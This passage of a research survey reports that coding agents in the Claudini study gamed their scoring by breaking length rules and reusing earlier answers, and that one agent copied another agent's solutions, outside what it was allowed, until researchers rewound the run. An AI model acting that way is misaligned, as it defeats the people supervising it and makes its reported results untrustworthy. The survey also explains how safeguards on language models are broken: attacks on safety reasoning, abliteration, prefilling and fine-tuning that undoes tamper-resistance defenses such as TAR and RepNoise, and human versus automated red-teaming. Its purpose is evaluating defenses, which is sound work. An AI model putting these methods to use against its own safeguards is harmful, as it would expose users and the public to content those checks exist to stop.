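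Chen and colleagues then tried three simple fixes on gpt-oss-20b, each of which checked the format of the input or the output. All three reduced the simplest attack's success rate to almost zero. After the researchers modified that attack, it succeeded 38–50% of the time on StrongREJECT requests despite the fixes. The strongest attack did not depend on the format and still succeeded 54–85% of the time. Testing only against the original version of the simplest attack would have made the fixes look like a complete solution.

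Chen and colleagues call safety reasoning "necessary but not sufficient" and want developers to protect the step from reasoning to answering. They also want models that can still refuse when the reasoning fails, as Phi-4 apparently did.

### Open-weight and hosted models

Two of the four attacks do not work on closed models such as Claude. One requires control over parts of the input format that the provider reserves, and the other requires gradients. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has access to both.

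An attacker may still control the format when using an open-weight model through a hosting service. Chen and colleagues ran the attack that depends on this control against gpt-oss through such a service, and it succeeded 57–70% of the time on the smaller model and 88–96% on the larger one. A service can change its software after learning of an attack. But OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that once the weights are public, it cannot add protections to other people's copies or revoke access.

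The other two attacks depend only on what the prompt contains, so Chen and colleagues could also try them on closed models. They sent 100 harmful requests to each of GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Harm scores ranged from 14% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 42% on GPT-5.4-nano. On the same requests, the strongest attack had scored 72–73% on the hosted gpt-oss models.

The closed models are therefore vulnerable too, but they resisted these attacks much better than the open-weight models. It's hard to say how much of the difference comes from better reasoning about safety, because the models also differ in general ability, other training and possibly filters. Chen and colleagues also developed the attacks mainly on gpt-oss, and attacks tailored to Claude might succeed more often. All three models now have successors.

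*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. Its automated attack used only the outputs of the hosted models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it nearly always succeeded within ten tries. However, Chen and colleagues had much less success with the same method on gpt-oss.

In a smaller study, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) also got past gpt-oss-20b with ordinary prompts, by combining familiar jailbreak techniques that had little effect separately. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with several. They used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two rates are one and five categories out of seven. This is weak evidence about how often such prompts work, but it is consistent with the idea that training against individual techniques does not cover their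 combinations.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

A defense that attackers can bypass may still stop many other attacks. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* that its main reasoning models use deliberative alignment and are safer in several respects than its earlier models without reasoning. But the models also differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same model with and without the safety reasoning.

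Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, did roughly this. They had a larger reasoning model write chains of thought about harmful and harmless requests with the relevant rules in view, then fine-tuned smaller models on the results. They attacked two of the small models before and after this training with PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompts after seeing the replies:

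| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68% | 18% |

The improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model is large. The smaller model may not reason well enough to benefit, but the two models also came from different companies and learned from different teachers, and two models are too few to separate these effects. Across a wider set of models, Pathmanathan and Huang found that larger and safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students.

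Pathmanathan and Huang call PAIR an adaptive attack, but it predates deliberative alignment and they did not adapt it to that defense. They ran it in its usual form, to a depth of only eight turns, and did not target the chain of thought. The 18% success rate therefore comes from one small, generic attack. It shows that safety reasoning can make a model considerably harder to jailbreak, but not what would happen if an attacker targeted the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues did.

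The trained models also gave inconsistent answers. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request in three benchmarks of fixed prompts. Of the requests that had produced a harmful answer on a single try, a significant fraction got safe answers in more than half of the eight samples. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency by asking again. If each try independently has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 67% for five tries when p is 20%.

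The harmful answers seemed to come from behavior that predated the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each trained model's activations with those of the original model and found that the activations were more similar on harmful answers than on safe ones. They used this finding to build another defense, which generates eight answers and keeps the one whose activations differ most from the original model's.

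On the fixed benchmarks, this selection reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28–35% relative to the rate for a single answer. Against PAIR, the rate fell only from 68% to 66% for the small model and stayed at 18% for the larger one. The clear gain on fixed prompts largely disappeared against an attacker who could revise them, even though the attack was not adapted to the new defense. Pathmanathan and Huang present the PAIR result as a sign that the selection does no damage.

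### Does more thinking time make a model safer?

If reasoning lets a model apply its rules to unfamiliar prompts, more reasoning might make the model harder to attack. Developers could then make models more robust without having to predict the attacks, as they must for adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks. They let the models think for longer and also gave the attacker more resources.

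Many of the tests were artificial so that it would be clear whether an attack had succeeded. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. The attacks included prompts containing many examples, an attacker model with up to 25 attempts, and an embedding-space attack.

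On these tasks, attacks generally succeeded less often as the models spent more time reasoning, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few cases it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

The exception was requests for help with harmful activities, the kind of attack that refusal training is supposed to stop. The attacker model often found a wording that the rules did not clearly forbid, and its success rate did not fall when the defending model thought for longer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the safety rules to the law and the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law but not to close a loophole. Even human raters often disagreed about whether an answer to such a request was harmful.

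OpenAI calls the evidence "preliminary" in its summary of the study, and the models tested are long obsolete. Later results on prompt injection, where the rule is fairly clear, are less encouraging. GPT-5 Mini, a newer reasoning model, failed in most agent scenarios against Nasr and colleagues' search attack. That experiment did not vary thinking time, so it does not refute the earlier finding, but it shows that an ability to reason and a fairly clear rule are not enough to stop a persistent attacker.

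The benefit also depends on whether the attacker can see the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that small open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when forced to think for longer, but only if the chain of thought was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could access it, more thinking consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of thought has more text that might be harmful or help an attacker.

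Anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss chains of thought to look safe, so that developers could monitor them for misbehaviour. It warned developers not to show them to users unfiltered. Wu and colleagues add that hiding the reasoning does not fully protect hosted models either, because attackers may be able to extract it or exploit tools that the model uses while reasoning.

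*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data, which may explain why it helps in some cases and not others. If so, models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, should gain the most. The paper tested this partly with white-box attacks on images. Less robust models gained little from extra thinking against strong attacks, but they did benefit when attackers were limited to smaller changes, which kept the inputs closer to the training data.

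If the hypothesis is right, thinking time cannot replace training against strong attacks, because an adaptive attacker can look for inputs far from the training data, where extra thinking helps least. The gpt-oss results fit this prediction. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the two attacks that depend only on the prompt's content succeeded more than 85% of the time at every level.

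## Do safeguards built to survive fine-tuning survive it?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can fine-tune it until it stops refusing, so they do not need a clever prompt to get past its safety reasoning. Any protection has to be in the weights and survive the user's changes to them.

Companies that keep their weights private also have reasons to want such protection. Some sell fine-tuning as a service, and a thief could publish stolen weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, add that US developers may face legal liability if their models are easy to fine-tune for harmful purposes. They re-tested RepNoise and TAR, two early safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, and found that both could fail against nearly the same attacks the safeguards' developers had tested them against.

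### RepNoise

RepNoise comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. Like latent adversarial training, it is a response to evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in the model. It tries to remove the information that fine-tuning would use to bring them back, by minimizing:

L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's general abilities. L_harmful is the same loss on harmful answers, and it is subtracted so that training makes those answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. α and β are constants.

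RepNoise's main innovation is a noise term that pushes activations towards noise throughout the network. Circuit breakers instead turn activations away from their old direction at a few layers. Without the noise term, RepNoise offered some resistance to weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama 2 7B Chat, which is now obsolete. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates, and a classifier scored the resulting answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model's average score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, it reached only 0.08 to 0.13, while extra refusal training gave no protection. Qi and colleagues describe the RepNoise result as the model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

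Rosati and colleagues expected RepNoise to generalize only to harmful data similar to the data used in the defense, and they acknowledged that a high learning rate could break it.

### TAR

TAR (tampering attack resistance), introduced by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, puts simulated fine-tuning attacks inside the training loop. Its main version is meant to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Training first pushes the model's activations on such text towards random vectors. It then repeats these steps 750 times:

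1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the restricted knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving its behaviour on ordinary text.

The objective resembles the min-max formula from image research:

min over θ of λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

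Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, E averages over attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance resistance against usefulness. TAR computes the gradient on the attacked copy and applies it to the original weights, because it is impractical to compute exactly how changing θ would affect the outcome of 64 more training steps.

When Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack. They switched to a loss that makes the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token, and the model then resisted the simulated attacks from start to finish.

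They measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge related to such weapons. Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. TAR reduced this to 24.0%, about the same as guessing, and fine-tuning attacks raised it to only 31.3% on average. After the same attacks, models with one of four other safeguards scored between 57% and 60%.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attackers and reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They had added some of these attackers after seeing them break earlier versions of TAR, so they had made some effort to adapt the tests to the defense. They acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

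A second version of TAR, designed to preserve refusals, was much weaker from the start. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against it, 72.5% against the ordinary Llama 3, and 84.8% against circuit breakers.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues tested the models that the two teams had released. They limited their attacks to fine-tuning, the only kind of attack either team claimed to resist, and checked their work with both teams.

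RepNoise's test code used the attacker's training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples and run each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The original scores were within the range of the new results, so they were correct, but they came from a single order that happened to suit the defense.

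TAR showed the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third restored accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the best of five shuffled runs, all three attacks restored it to above 60%. An attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best model, so the best run is the right one to count. If only one run in five succeeds, the safeguard still makes the attack take about five times as much compute, but this is much weaker than the original claim.

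Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's own fine-tuning code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. RepNoise became as vulnerable as the undefended model, and the attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently. RepNoise's original code had trained the attacker's model to predict the questions and the blank padding as well as the harmful answers. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise, so the original test was a poor measure of how it handled new questions.

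To choose better attack settings against TAR, they looked at what happened during an attack. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss jumped. They suspected that these steps changed the weights enough to damage the model before it could relearn anything. TAR therefore seemed to depend on the attack going wrong at the start, a pattern Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid with their choice of loss. Exploding gradients had similarly made some image defenses look robust.

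One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over 30 steps and then kept it constant, and it sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues extended this warm-up to 100 steps, so that the first updates were very small, and lowered the rate afterwards. The attack then largely restored the model's accuracy every time, with about the same amount of computation.

They raised the first released TAR model's accuracy on WMDP without fine-tuning it. The standard WMDP test compares the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. When they instead put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full written answers, accuracy rose from about 25% to more than 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues then released a second model, after finding biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other knowledge. Changing the format did not raise the second model's accuracy, but fine-tuning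 still did. The shuffling, trainer and warm-up results come from this second model.

Qi and colleagues also criticized averaging results over 28 attackers. In the biology tests, 20 of the 28 used variations of the same fine-tuning method on the same data. Only two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and both broke TAR. For example, if these two restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 28%, the average would be below 31%, even though anyone could succeed by choosing one of the two attacks that worked.

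### Side effects and unlearning

TAR also did more damage to the model's ordinary abilities than the original paper had shown:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
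| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Much of the loss came from nonsensical output. The second model also gave garbled answers to many basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" Both models complied with more harmful requests than the original did, possibly because the new training had weakened the effects of their refusal training.

These failures also make the original safety result harder to interpret. A model that can no longer write sensible answers may score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has forgotten little of that knowledge.

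Qi and colleagues tested whether the information was gone by fine-tuning the models on unrelated material, which should not restore knowledge a model has really lost. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's accuracy on the biology questions largely recovered after fine-tuning on the data it was supposed to retain, which contained none of the restricted text.

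The two methods had therefore hidden much of the information instead of removing it. A low WMDP score may show only that a model doesn't answer in the form the test requires. Another team found similar problems with other unlearning methods at about the same time. Qi and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a model has unlearned something should at least vary the prompt format and try fine-tuning on unrelated data.

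They don't conclude that RepNoise and TAR are useless. Both might make some attacks harder or protect against accidental damage, which would support a narrower claim.

### Searching for the best attack on each model

The TAR results showed that an attack's success can depend heavily on a few fine-tuning settings. TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, automatically searches for the settings that make an attack most effective. In 2026 they tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could select a model that agrees to every request but is too damaged to give useful answers.

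At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 for each of the 21 models. Jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written in the style of a jailbreak, produced the highest score for 14 of the models. Tests on two larger models gave similar results, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reaching 0.93.

Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, including circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. The triplet-loss defense by Simko and colleagues had done well against prompts and embedding-space attacks, but its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It helped more against harmless fine-tuning, after which the average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

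Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps on data that was at most 2% harmful. After tuning, the defense Booster cut the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B. This could matter for a company that sells fine-tuning and has customers who slip a few harmful examples into ordinary data. Neither defense would stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards, since the full-strength attack still produced harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 against both.

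*TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results in a "tamper resistance integral". Unlike a score taken after an attack, this could distinguish a safeguard that fails immediately from one that fails only after many steps. Tests with the benchmark also revealed failures in existing defenses.

### Removing the safeguards without fine-tuning

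RepNoise and TAR were designed to stop attackers from training a model to be harmful. But a model has usually learned a lot of harmful material during pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, and an attacker may only need to stop it from refusing. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two simple ways to stop a model from refusing.

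Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks, abliteration and prefilling, on TAR and on SEAM, a "self-destructing" safeguard that links harmful and harmless learning so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. Abliteration is a white-box attack that finds the direction in a model's activations most closely associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. It requires no training or gradients. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer.

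Prefilling had little effect on the 8-billion-parameter models. Abliteration changed the attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B as follows:

| Set of requests | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. This makes sense, because its self-destruct mechanism only works if the attacker fine-tunes the model.

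TAR appears to have done better, but the evidence is inconsistent. The paper gives the same attack a 33% success rate against TAR on HarmBench in one place and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, the paper gives 26%, while a separate experiment with the same base model found 83%. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 68.0% to 47.4%. In the separate experiment, ordinary harmful fine-tuning succeeded 75.8% of the time with RepNoise and 76.6% without it.

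The abliteration rates in the table count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. A single version chosen at random succeeded only 4–5% of the time against SEAM. But an attacker can first test the versions on other requests and keep the ten best. Those ten gave a success rate of 70–96%, so the large number of attempts explains little of the result.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop abstract on the same two attacks, summarizes the change as a rise from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The 16% figure matches Kuo and colleagues' result for abliteration on a small Llama model with TAR. The starting figure of under 10% does not hold for TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded without an attack.

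Another 2026 abstract, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reports that similar attacks substantially increased harmful answers from three models. One had a self-destructing safeguard, and another had safety built into its pretraining.

Kuo and colleagues then tried to defend against abliteration by simulating it during training. On a small Gemma model with no other safeguard, this reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. When they combined the method with TAR on Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. The protection is partial, and each new kind of attack may need its own addition to the training loop. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust safeguard would have to eliminate the harmful knowledge.

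### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

The filter has two stages. First, a program keeps every document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. These make up more than 90% of the total. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more of the listed terms.

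The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can consistently undo those earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Some filtered models also had circuit breakers, which helped with a different problem.

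A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers made this harder, but no combination of defenses resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't protect a model that already exists. It works better against harms that depend on specialist knowledge than against harms like threatening messages, which a model can write using ordinary language that no developer could remove from the data.

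The durability result comes from the method's developers. TamperBench did not test filtering, because its main experiments measure refusals. The filtered models were small and had not been trained as chat assistants, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to the much larger models that people use as assistants.

Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rough calculation supports the cost estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens requires about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One high-end graphics processor running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take around nine hours, which costs less than $30 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Many processors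 working in parallel would finish in minutes.

This is the price of an attack that the filtered models still largely resisted, so undoing the filter completely would cost more. The attacker would also have to find hundreds of millions of tokens of suitable text, which could be harder than paying for the computation. But a company or a government could easily afford a larger attack, and it has to succeed only once, because the attacker can then share the altered weights with everyone else.

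## Who finds the attacks that work: people, algorithms or AI agents?

Researchers broke the safeguard TAR by watching one attack fail and changing its settings by hand. TamperBench later automated that kind of tuning. For attacks that use only prompts, people can write the prompts themselves or run a search algorithm, and AI agents can now write new algorithms. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works if a stronger attacker could have succeeded, so it matters which kind of attacker finds the most attacks that work.

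### People against six algorithms

In 2024, Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI asked experienced jailbreakers to attack four defenses through a chat interface. All four were built on Llama 3 8B, which is now obsolete. The first two were circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT). The third, DERTA, trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth, the closed model Cygnet, also uses circuit breakers.

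The attackers worked through 240 HarmBench requests for each defense:

1. One person had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer.
2. If the result fell short, a second person started again without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and a second reviewer checked the new result.
4. GPT-4o judged the approved conversations and discarded between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defense.

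Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three open models using HarmBench's default settings. Four of the attacks needed only a model's outputs, and two, including GCG, needed its weights.

| Defense | People | Ensemble (any of six algorithms) | Best single algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
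| Cygnet | 70.4% | not run | 0% in the original paper |

People beat the ensemble by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The Cygnet figures are harder to compare, because the original tests may have used a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The attackers also used a programming interface that, unlike Cygnet's public chat page, did not end a conversation once the safeguard triggered. The 70.4% counts only successes before the safeguard triggered, and including later ones would raise it to 77.5%.

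Li and colleagues warn against treating these results as proof that people are better attackers. People could hold conversations of any length, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. Every algorithm had to succeed with a single prompt. The study also limited people by time and algorithms by number of steps, and the human attacks cost far more. But a real attacker could spend longer than 30 minutes, and would probably want a few harmful answers instead of 240.

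Adaptation probably explains part of the gap too. In a survey after the tests, several attackers said the circuit-breaker model broke down into gibberish at particular words, so they changed their vocabulary. One found that a trick they had relied on against Cygnet barely worked on LAT, so they developed another. The six algorithms, by contrast, ran with settings chosen for other models. Nasr and colleagues later beat circuit breakers completely with an automated attacker, so the 5.4% in the table reflects those six algorithms and their settings, not a limit on what automation can do.

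Li and colleagues also tested an unlearning method called RMU on Llama 3 8B. They rewrote 43 multiple-choice questions about biology with possible weapons uses as open-ended questions. The attackers had no training in biosecurity and struggled to finish in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The share of questions for which people recovered answers was 25.6 points higher than for the ensemble of algorithms and 39.6 points higher than for the best single algorithm. RMU had therefore left some of the knowledge in the model, as RepNoise and TAR did, and here attackers reached it through conversation alone.

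### A crowd against a search program

Nasr and colleagues held a contest as part of their study of twelve defenses. In 29 scenarios, people and the evolutionary search attack attempted the same injections against the same combinations of model and defense. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The 100% is the combined score of many people, usually a few hundred per scenario, while the search had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so several independent runs would probably have broken more scenarios.

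Individual results were much closer. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, while the other two contestants did worse than it did. Even this comparison is rough, because contestants put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Most contest submissions failed. When the target was GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, at most 0.3% of submissions worked. Contestants saw each model under a false name and did not know whether a defense was present, so they could adapt only to the behaviour they observed. Some were beginners, and some may have submitted prompts with a script. The average submission is therefore a poor measure of human skill, but the success of the whole crowd doesn't show what one attacker could do either. A comparison between people and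 machines can favour either side depending on which measure it uses.

### Agents that attack image defenses

An AI agent can read a defense's code, write an attack program, run it and revise it after seeing the result. These steps were most of the work for the researchers who broke the image defenses of 2018 and 2020. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this work alone.

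The test used 75 implementations of image defenses, 51 from published research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten known defenses to be easy to analyse. The agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change them. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defenses in research code. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defenses in research code. An agent that can solve an exercise may therefore still fail on the messier code of a real defense.

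Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps to see where agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defenses running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and completed an attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. When a defense obscured its gradients, the central difficulty in the 2018 studies, the agent never found the right fix. Giving the agent a published paper on how to break the defense didn't help much.

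These agents could apply a standard attack but could not adapt it when it failed. This result is out of date, because agents have become far better at programming since early 2025.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, asked coding agents to invent better white-box attacks on language models. The agents wrote search programs like GCG, which look for a string that forces a chosen output, rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

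The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It started with the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods and then repeated a cycle:

1. Read the existing methods and their scores.
2. Propose a new method and write the code.
3. Run it on a fixed set of practice targets, with a fixed amount of computation.
4. Study the result and start again.

The score was the average token-forcing loss, so lower was better. Because every method had the same amount of computation, an agent could not win by searching longer.

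An agent that runs 100 experiments on the same few targets might find something that works only on those targets. The researchers guarded against this in several ways. The practice targets were sequences of ten random tokens, which have no meaning for an attack to exploit. The agent moved between three small models from different families as its progress slowed. The final scores came from targets the agent had never had access to, and some came from new models as well.

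In the hardest test, which changed the model, the task and the level of protection, the researchers used the best methods from the random-token exercise for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign 70B. The attacker had to make the model print one chosen word instead of following the user's instruction. The best agent-written methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even though the agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection.

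The researchers also tuned the 25 best earlier methods with a standard optimization program, running 100 trials for each. This makes it unlikely that the agent did better only because the earlier methods had bad default settings. However, the tuning used just one of the three practice models, so it had less opportunity than the agent to find settings that also work on other models.

In a separate test, the agent attacked gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model that checks messages against a written safety policy. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its best method got the model to pass 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. A second, independent run produced a very different algorithm that reached 75%.

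The Meta-SecAlign result matters because a program wrote a better attack than specialists had published. It adds little to what was known about the defense, which Nasr and colleagues had already broken without access to the weights. The study did not include people writing prompts, so it doesn't show how agents compare with skilled jailbreakers.

### Old ideas in new combinations

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In one experiment, they started with only GCG and internet access instead of the full library. Claude Opus 4.6's lowest practice loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

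Most of the progress came from combining parts of existing methods and then tuning the result. The final version of the best method was one of 46 variants that differed only in their settings. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to restart a stalled search. *Claudini* suggests that the experimental setup may partly explain this, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea, while a human researcher can try half-formed ones.

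This limits how far the results apply to new defenses. An agent with a good library may quickly break a defense that fails for a familiar reason. The study gives much weaker evidence that an agent could break a defense when doing so takes an idea nobody has published. But the researchers who re-attacked published defenses in 2020 and 2025 rarely needed such ideas.

The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed, trying many random starting points and reusing earlier answers. Its practice score improved greatly, but its methods did no better on held-out targets. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in eight attempts that lowered the loss without producing a better algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop using it. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers and tried to build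 on them, so the researchers rewound the run. Testing on held-out targets exposed the first kind of cheating, but human supervisors had to deal with the others.

Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, matched the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 on the random-token test and beat it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, 92% to 84%. Developers therefore can't assume that only a few companies have access to an attacker this capable.

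### Do agents now match people?

OpenAI made the most direct comparison in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The model, also called GPT-Red, learned by attacking a group of models being trained at the same time to resist it. It can test drafts on the target and see the responses before submitting an attack. It may change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, which is roughly what a real outsider could do.

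The human results came from a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The contest's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI rebuilt the contest's scenarios, which differ from those GPT-Red was trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's public announcement, reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%.

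The size of this gap depends on how the human figure counts success. Wallace and colleagues say they compared average attack success rates, which suggests that 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. In the contest Nasr and colleagues held, participants together broke every selected scenario, although most submissions failed. Access to the target also made a large difference. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 without the special training did about as well as people, and it did substantially better when it could test its attacks first. A fairer comparison would give people and GPT-Red the same number of tries and count their successes the same way.

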